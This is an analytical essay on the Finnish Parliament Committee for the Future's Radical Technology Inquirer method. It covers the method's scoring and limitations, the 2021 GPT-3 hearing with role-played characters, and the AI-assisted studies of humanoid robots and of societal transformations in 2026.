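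The authors also underestimated what AI could do for their own method. In 2022 Linturi and colleagues rejected using AI for the scoring because they thought it would be weak at understanding social needs. The next full study, completed in 2026, used generative AI in most steps, according to EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer* page.

### What moved faster or slower

The 2016 review found that 18 of the top 25 technologies had made significant progress in less than three years. The fastest included DNA sequencing, self-driving cars, 3D printing and solar energy. Some technologies from lower groups had also moved quickly, such as quadcopters, human organ regrowth and trains in vacuum tubes, which had been in the bottom group. Linturi said augmented reality glasses were "on the threshold of a very broad market breakthrough". This forecast was premature. Six years later he and his co-authors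 still described the glasses as expensive and bulky, with too few applications.

The 2018 volume compared whole networks by how much the total value of the technologies relevant to each had grown since 2013, on a logarithmic scale. Passenger transport came first at 6.7, followed by logistics, work and income, and the automation of work. Learning (1.0) and help for people with disabilities (0.8) came last. The volume blamed these low scores on entrenched power structures in education and a lack of investment in technology for disabled people.

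This comparison measures how much scores rose, not how much people's lives changed, so passenger transport could rank first while driverless services were still at the pioneering stage. The order of the networks is also more informative than the size of the differences, because the authors had redesigned the scoring in the meantime.

### What a high score predicts

In his foreword to the 2016 review, Vähämäki wrote that the model could predict how fast and how probably groups of technologies would progress. The evidence is the average rate of progress in each of the 2013 groups:

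| Rank in 2013 | Average rate of progress by 2016 |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.64 |
| 26–50 | 3.36 |
| 51–75 | 3.00 |
| 76–100 | 2.76 |

The order is as predicted, and the authors' explanation is plausible, though they have not tested it. A technology with uses in many fields can attract money from several industries, and if one field resists it, others remain. The 2013 scores already included maturity and research activity, so Linturi did not find the result very surprising, though he did not consider it trivial. He had also helped to give the original scores and was now reviewing the progress himself. Much of his evidence was news chosen by enthusiasts, who may have followed the most promising technologies most closely. The figures are encouraging, but an outside evaluator would need to repeat the exercise before anyone relied on them.

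A high total mostly indicates breadth across networks. Cloud computing got 57 network points without scoring 20 in any one network, while curing and preventing dementia got 44, including 20 for health care. Multiplying by maturity gave cloud computing 399 points and dementia 132. The health care scores are therefore more useful than the overall ranking to an MP who works on health policy.

The authors defend their preference for breadth with the example of the internet in 1993, which would have scored only 1–5 points in most networks but still had a high total. The example is good, but they chose it knowing that the internet had succeeded, and it doesn't show how many technologies with equally broad promise came to little.

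Another limitation is that each technology has a single maturity value for all 20 networks, although augmented reality glasses are much closer to being ready for maintenance work than for entertainment. Linturi and colleagues reply that they lacked the resources for separate values, and that investment in one field usually helps the others. They also leave out indirect effects. If virtual reality reduced the demand for physical goods, for example, the logistics score would not change.

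### Dependence on a few authors

In 2013 the three authors and Olli Hietanen, the Committee's permanent expert, set the network scores through "ad hoc judgments". Linturi admitted in 2016 that the result depended too much on each evaluator's ability to understand and remember what every technology could do. In 2018 he and Kuusi gave initial scores, which 88 experts discussed in 12 workshops before the two settled the final figures.

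The 2022 article lists the strong role of two authors as the method's first limitation. It explains that 5 points must mean the same in every network, and that nobody is an expert on all the networks. Separate panels would need an unrealistic amount of time to learn about each other's fields. This is a good reason for one pair to make the final adjustments, but a second pair could still score a sample independently to show how much the ranking depends on who does the scoring.

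RTI partly addresses Kuusi's 2004 warning about quality control, because readers can see the points and follow the links. The 2022 article was also peer-reviewed by a journal. It is still an account by people close to the work, since its authors included Vähämäki, who had chaired the subcommittee behind the method, and Maria Höyssä, the Committee's senior adviser. The article discloses both connections.

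Vähämäki's own praise is less useful. He called the 2018 volume "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies". In 2016 he had argued that the first study must be unique because nobody who discussed it had objected when he said so, which is weak evidence of uniqueness.

### Opportunities and risks

The scoring method emphasises opportunities. Most of the criteria for points refer to benefits or value. Harmful uses can also score, and the total does not separate them from beneficial ones. For example, power lasers and ray guns got 1 point in logistics because they can disrupt traffic.

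The volumes do discuss threats elsewhere. Linturi's slides rate the transformation of each network against ten social aims, with up to three pluses and three minuses. On income differences and unemployment, the automation of work gets two pluses and three minuses. But these ratings do not affect the ranking, which the Committee presented most prominently. Vähämäki also described the legislative objectives as ways to streamline the adoption of technologies. The 2022 article is more balanced and lets politicians decide whether to speed up or slow down a transformation.

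The method also assumes considerable change from the start. In 2022 the authors wrote that they had been somewhat surprised, and alarmed, to find a plausible challenger regime in all 20 networks. But one of their conditions for a properly defined network was that its challenger should tend to become more plausible over the next 20 years, so the finding is partly a result of the definition.

Toni Ahlqvist, who co-wrote the 2013 volume, wrote a separate study of conflicts around radical technologies (TuVJ 4/2018), a subject that has no column in the RTI ranking. The study's title translates as "Sociotechnical confrontations of the future", and its subtitle describes the approach as dialectical futures research, which studies the future through opposing forces. In 2019, the Committee for the Future cited the study as an example of the ethical side of its technology assessment.

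### Volumes on genes, platforms, the pandemic and sustainability

The study of genetic engineering (TuVJ 3/2020) came about because the European Commission was asking member states about new genomic techniques. Finland's Board for Gene Technology asked the Committee whether it had considered the subject since 2018, and the study updated the information on the relevant technologies within the RTI framework.

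*Pandemic technologies* (TuVJ 4/2020), a volume on technology in the COVID-19 pandemic, used the same 20 networks. According to its summary, technology was most relevant in health care, followed by work and income, and then exchange.

*Towards a better future* by Linturi (2021) (TuVJ 1/2021, in Finnish 5/2020), the volume on sustainable development, first describes each challenger regime as if it had become normal, well regulated and free of major problems. It then uses a questionnaire to assess how the regime would help or hinder each of the UN's sustainable development goals. The assessment covers threats and conflicts between goals, which the RTI ranking does not. Because it starts from a best case, the volume is more useful for deciding what to aim for than for predicting what will happen.

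The Committee for the Future covered platforms in a separate volume outside the RTI series, *Sharing economy and platform work* (TuVJ 3/2018), which combines a study by Mats Nylund with experts' comments and the results of a workshop. Nylund proposes in his title that Finland should pioneer a sustainable gig economy. The experts connected platform work with the welfare state, whose structures had developed alongside regular employment.

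### Who used the method

RTI got more attention than most of the Committee's earlier technology studies. Newspapers were still writing about the 2013 volume more than a year after it came out, and hundreds of articles, theses and reports, most of them Finnish, have cited or covered the 2018 one. The press was especially interested in future skills and professions. Ministries, companies' research departments and teachers read it, and the City of Helsinki used it in long-term planning, according to Linturi and colleagues. Sitra used the 2013 volume as its main source on technology for a report on sustainable well-being. The Committee drew on RTI in its formal report on the transformation of work and in statements on AI and digitalisation in Europe.

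Abroad, the OECD included the method in its 2016 science and technology outlook. The European Commission paid for its own version, which came out in 2019 as *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the future*. That version started from the 2013 method because the 2018 revision was not available during the project's main data collection. The Committee told the other parliaments in the EPTA network about RTI, but the accounts of its use do not name any that adopted it.

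Decisions are harder to trace back to the method. Linturi wrote in 2016 that many little-known topics from the first volume had since moved forward in government, and that some had led to regulatory changes that opened new markets. He did not say how much of this was due to the volume, and some might have happened anyway.

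## Volumes on AI and robots, and volumes made with AI, 2022–2026

AI became a regular subject in the Committee in 2018, when neural networks came first in the RTI ranking. That year the Committee warned Parliament's Grand Committee, which handles EU affairs, that legislators did not yet have a clear picture of what new kinds of AI were or might do. It recommended experiments, ethical reflection and a way to turn the experience into law. The members recall this in their foreword to *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* by Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues (2022), the Committee's first volume devoted to AI. Within four years the Committee had also published a volume that it expected AI to read.

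### A survey by twenty authors

The 2022 volume, TuVJ 1/2022, has a title that means "AI solutions now and in the future" and is in Finnish, with forewords in Swedish and English. Nineteen researchers, mostly from VTT and six Finnish universities, wrote the first 18 chapters. The Committee asked each to describe a field of AI, explain how it could change society and end with messages for politicians and citizens. The chapters first cover what AI can do, such as analysing data, handling language and controlling robots. They then cover its uses in public services, health care, cities and science, followed by AI literacy, ethics, data security and the environment. Risto Linturi wrote the last two chapters.

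Parliament used the book before it was printed. While the authors were writing, the government sent the Committee five papers on EU policy for AI and digital technology. The Committee asked permission to treat the chapters as expert statements. *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan asiantuntijasuunnitelma* (2021), the Committee's plan for the hearings, lists the experts under headings that nearly match the book's chapter titles. The Committee then answered all five papers in a single statement based largely on the chapters. The book's influence is easier to trace than that of most earlier technology volumes.

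In the foreword, the members warn that a human-like interface can give a false impression of human-like intelligence, even when people know they are talking to a machine. They also fear that carelessly designed systems could leave nobody in control, or only those who control the algorithms. To keep European data under European control, they suggest breaking up companies like Google or building an "OpenAI-style decentralised, user-driven ecosystem". OpenAI was an odd model to choose, since Linturi reports in the same book that Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in the company and obtained the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on Microsoft's platform.

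### Muskie and Saara

The book grew out of an unusual hearing. Experts on foreign and security policy had told the Committee that GPT-3 might soon hold millions of conversations at once on social media, with people hardly able to tell they were talking to a machine. The Committee was also preparing a statement on the EU's strategic foresight and wanted to know whether AI could help with that work. The Committee asked Linturi to arrange a demonstration.

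GPT-3 reads a text and predicts the next word, then the next, and so on. To turn this into a conversation, Linturi used an online service called Project December. The user first describes a scene and a character. The service sends GPT-3 the description, the user's line and a blank line for the character, which GPT-3 fills in. The service sends the whole conversation again for each new answer.

Linturi and Maria Höyssä, the Committee's permanent expert, prepared a character called Muskie, a technology entrepreneur modelled on Elon Musk, and another called Saara, an expert in environmental policy modelled on the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. They gave each character a description of a few sentences and a sample line. After some practice conversations, they reworded questions that MPs had sent in advance and put them to both characters.

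| Subject | Muskie | Saara |
|---|---|---|
| How Finland can advance the UN's Agenda 2030 | Develop small GPT-3 devices for cheap teaching | Educate politicians, the public and the young |
| What a small country can do about the climate | Develop radical technology | Set an example |
| Mental health problems | "This problem cannot be solved" | Basic income and guaranteed housing |
| Finland's low birth rate | Immigration, otherwise no solution | Finland has "enough people"; later, make it easier to combine work and family |

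At the online meeting, the Committee put its questions in writing, mainly about poverty, and the members discussed the answers aloud. Muskie recommended gradual reforms and more local production and power, and said that technology had almost unlimited potential but was not advanced enough. Saara listed causes of poverty, from long-term unemployment to disability, and recommended good jobs close to where people live. Finally, the members asked Muskie and Saara about their weekend plans and whether these involved colours. Muskie described plans for a dance against a green-brown background, and Saara called herself "a multi-colored AI".

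Linturi concluded that GPT-3 had kept to its roles very consistently, and that the description of the character affected the answers much more than any bias in the training data. He thought such descriptions might be one solution to biased data. The transcripts support only part of this. They show that a few sentences can steer the model, but it partly repeated what it had been given. Saara's sample line included "Finland can show the way", and Saara repeated the phrase in three successive answers to the MPs' advance questions. The characters also strayed from their roles. Muskie opposed meat subsidies on the grounds that they subsidise animal suffering, and Saara wanted the forest industry to export more. Nobody put the same questions to GPT-3 without a character, so the experiment cannot show what underlying bias remained.

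Linturi made clear that nobody could rely on the answers as facts. Muskie told the MPs that he ran a start-up in Russia, which was not in his description. Saara said that renovating buildings to save energy could create over 500,000 jobs in Finland, "nearly half of the workforce", though 500,000 is about a fifth. Saara also credited Sitra with the idea of a Nordic technology hub outside the big cities. Linturi's summary repeats this as Sitra's view without giving a source, so an unchecked claim got into a parliamentary document.

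He thought such conversations were mainly useful for preparation. Before a hearing, a committee could discuss the subject with several different characters, find questions it had missed and put them to human experts, who often see little beyond their own specialty. This is a sensible use because the characters' answers can prompt useful questions even when they are wrong.

Committee for the Future (2021) announced in a press release on 9 April that it was probably the first parliamentary committee in the world to hear an AI. Its chair, Joakim Strand, called the meeting one of the most interesting ever. The Committee was more restrained in its formal statement a month later, *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021), writing that AI does not understand the text it produces and can therefore combine surprising things, which might help people to think "outside the box". It also reported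 further uses in foresight from its other experts, such as finding early signs of change in patent databases, sorting observations, condensing many possible futures into a few scenarios and tracking which scenario is coming true. It asked the EU to start a programme to develop such methods. These documents record only the Committee's own reactions and don't show how the press received the hearing.

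GPT-3 could not be relied on to reason or do arithmetic, and its longer texts tended to contradict themselves or drift off topic. Today's leading systems solve open problems in mathematics, look up sources and carry out long tasks on their own. The finding about roles remains more relevant, because users still steer AI by describing who it should be and what it should do.

Linturi contrasted AI whose values companies and regulators decide with "support intelligence" (*tukiäly*), whose values and character each user chooses. He preferred support intelligence and thought the European Commission's proposed AI Act overlooked it, although he admitted that some users would ask for help with harmful aims. He wanted every EU citizen to have an adjustable AI at least as good as GPT-3 in their own language, as a public service like libraries and broadcasting. By the time the book came out, OpenAI had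 stopped allowing the kind of free role-playing he had used, citing the risks.

### Humanoid robots

By early 2025 the first humanoid robots were on sale, and the Committee published a volume on them, *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (TuVJ 1/2025). Frans Björkroth of the University of Turku and Maria Jussila wrote it with Höyssä, Linturi and Taina Eriksson. They started writing in autumn 2024 and were still updating the text in March 2025.

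The study aimed to foresee how humanoid robots might change society up to the 2040s and to find out how well AI could help with such foresight. RTI took a lot of work, especially the step in which experts and interested parties think of a technology's possible effects. According to EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight*, the project was also meant to show how best to use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model bases its answer on relevant passages retrieved from a set of documents.

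The authors taught a large language model the principles of RTI and used it in three phases:

1. They refined the descriptions of the 20 value-producing networks so that AI could work with them.
2. They used the model to look for possible effects of the robots in each network, in several rounds.
3. They had the effects assessed systematically by rules of thumb.

Experts then decided what was relevant. Ville Vähämäki, who chaired the steering group, wrote that AI had cut the time needed to a fraction and had been "a catalyst, not a substitute". An appendix describes the steps.

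The most useful result was that the model gave a wider range of answers when the authors made it look for connections between the robots and each goal of a network, from viewpoints they had chosen in advance. When they asked open questions, it gave the most likely and already familiar answers. They concluded that the quality of the answers depended on the quality of the questions, and that the results would have been more random without the RTI framework.

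They also found that AI, carefully guided, identified effects more comprehensively than experts had with the same method, though they were judging their own experiment. The finding is plausible, since a model does not tire when assessing many networks. But a longer list of effects is not necessarily more accurate, and most of the predictions cannot be tested for years.

The study profiles 11 companies and their robots, including Tesla's Optimus, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Unitree's G1. It defines humanoid robots as machines that walk on two legs, work in places built for people and use human tools. The English text calls them "primate-like", probably because the Finnish word for "having hands" can also mean "primate".

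Björkroth and colleagues expect the effects to appear over the next 5 to 20 years. For manufacturing, the AI analysis listed mass unemployment among less skilled workers, new social classes based on robot ownership, better products and more local production. For "remote impact", or what people can do at a distance, it listed robots that stand in for absent people, emotional attachment to these robots, anonymous crime and terrorism, and a market for robot insurance. The lists don't indicate how likely each effect is, and a politician could hardly use them to set priorities.

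In their summary, the authors worry mainly about a division between people who have access to robots and people who do not. They also expect robots to strengthen several challenger regimes, such as remote services, the sharing economy and decentralised production. Europe has fallen behind the United States and China, so it may have to adopt robots whose decisions follow values it did not choose and cannot inspect. The authors recommend deciding early which technologies Europe needs to develop itself, because first choices can be hard to reverse. They compare this with Finland's choice of F-35 fighters.

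The policy sections mostly deal with harms, including the loss of crafts and apprenticeships, dependence on robots for care and company, and pressure on unemployment insurance. This is a welcome change from the RTI rankings, which emphasize opportunities. The authors describe progress in the field as "unstoppable", but they also expect regulation, costs and people's discomfort with almost-human machines to affect how quickly robots spread. The second view is more useful to a parliament because it implies that lawmakers' decisions can affect the outcome.

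### A report written for AI to read

In his foreword to the robot study, Vähämäki proposed using AI to update the whole list of 100 technologies in 2026. By then AI had improved again. During the pilot, Linturi and colleagues became able to also scan for new technologies using generative AI in "deep research" mode, which searches many sources and writes up what it finds. The Committee's Facebook group had previously done this scanning.

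The result is TuVJ 2/2026, *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), which has the same five authors as the robot study. It looks ahead to 2045 and is the latest volume in the RTI series. EPTA's page on the method wrongly gives the volume's number as 2/2025.

The volume sorts the 100 technologies into 12 groups and assesses them against the same 20 networks as before. It now describes each technology as a bundle aimed at a bottleneck, meaning a technical, economic, institutional or practical obstacle that holds back several fields. This makes the list depend less on which products are in the news. Readers can start from the technologies or the networks, each of which has its own summary.

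AI now does more of the work. In the robot study, the authors tested it mainly on the effects of one technology, but in 2026 they used it in most steps for all 100 technologies, within analytical limits they had set. The 2026 volume's two stated goals were to find out how far AI could support a complete RTI study and to update the forecasts.

The summary takes up 90 pages, and the actual results are in more than 2,000 pages of appendices:

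- a table of the expected effects of all 100 technologies on all 20 networks
- an entry for each technology, with sources, a maturity assessment and its expected fields of impact
- the expected effects arranged by network
- the descriptions of the technologies that guided the search for evidence
- the descriptions of the networks that guided the search for effects
- the scoring criteria

With 2,000 pairs of technology and network, this comes to about a page per pair. At two minutes a page, reading it all once would take about 67 hours. The appendices are designed primarily for AI systems and have a standard structure, so a system can find what it needs without reading everything. Anyone can download the package, which includes instructions, and connect it to an AI model of their choice.

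Linturi also built a chatbot, RTI-GPT, which answers questions from the data. It runs on ChatGPT and works with a free account, though paying for longer reasoning can give deeper answers. A teacher could ask it how the technologies might affect schools and then ask follow-up questions. The chatbot is close to the support intelligence that Linturi had called for in 2022, but it runs on a service owned by OpenAI, the company that had blocked his earlier approach. The authors chose ChatGPT because it let them share the chatbot free of charge. In 2018 the Committee had said that public authorities must not depend on opaque AI bought from elsewhere. The downloadable package partly addresses this concern by letting readers use the data with another model.

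### Breadth against reliability

AI adds breadth because it can go through every pairing of a technology with a network, give reasons, and repeat the work when the technology changes. A small committee with little money could hardly get this much material any other way.

Invented sources are the most obvious danger. Saara's remark about Sitra had no reference, while each technology entry in the 2026 volume comes with its sources. This is an improvement, but a genuine source may still not support the sentence that cites it. The authors argued in 2025 that detailed documentation allows others to judge the method's reliability. That is true only if somebody checks the documentation, and its length makes this less likely. A reviewer could check a random sample of a few hundred references and publish the error rate, which would be more informative than adding more documentation.

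Bias is harder to see. After the GPT-3 hearing, the Committee wrote that an AI's answers "depend entirely" on the values people have programmed into it. This is overstated, because the training data matters too, but the warning is sound. Toni Ahlqvist had written in the 2018 study of conflicts around technology that AI makes it easy to mistake political and value-laden information for objective data. An RTI score looks objective, but if one model describes a network, finds the effects and assesses them, its mistakes can all be biased in the same direction. The old objection to RTI was that too much depended on two authors. AI makes it easy to have several models score the same technologies and to publish where they disagree.

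Björkroth and colleagues warn that the quality of the chatbot's answers varies between models even when the data and instructions are identical. Two MPs could therefore ask the same question and get different answers, both of which would appear to come from a parliamentary publication. Anyone quoting the volume should cite the appendix rather than the chatbot.

A more basic doubt is whether the Committee needed more foresight. In 2020 it commissioned a study (TuVJ 6/2020) of how earlier reports had anticipated pandemics, data breaches and other risks. The reports had predicted many of them quite well, but the information did not reach the people who could have used it. Another 2,000 pages will not solve that problem on their own. The chatbot might help if it gives busy officials the two paragraphs they need, so the volume's success depends more on how people use the chatbot than on how many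 effects the volume lists.

### Reception in 2025 and 2026

The robot study's clearest effect was on the Committee's own work, since it led directly to the 2026 volume. There is little evidence so far of what outsiders thought of either one. The Committee for the Future's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 20/2026 vp* (2026) records that on 29 April 2026 the members agreed to hold a morning coffee for newspapers' editorial writers before the new RTI report came out. This shows that the members wanted attention from opinion pages as well as technology reporters, but it does not show whether they got it.

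On 25 February 2026 the Committee for the Future heard a cyber security specialist, an analyst of hybrid threats and a university researcher on AI's threats and opportunities, according to its minutes, *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026). At the same meeting its vice-chair, Timo Harakka, reported on a trip to the AI Impact Summit in Delhi.

The hearing was part of the Committee's work on the government's scenarios for 2045. In the Committee's formal report on the scenarios, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), experts praise their quality but say that radical technological developments should have been integrated better into the overall picture. The new RTI volume could fill this gap. The experts also complain that the government gave no probabilities, which made it harder for politicians to set priorities. The same objection applies to the lists of effects in the robot study.
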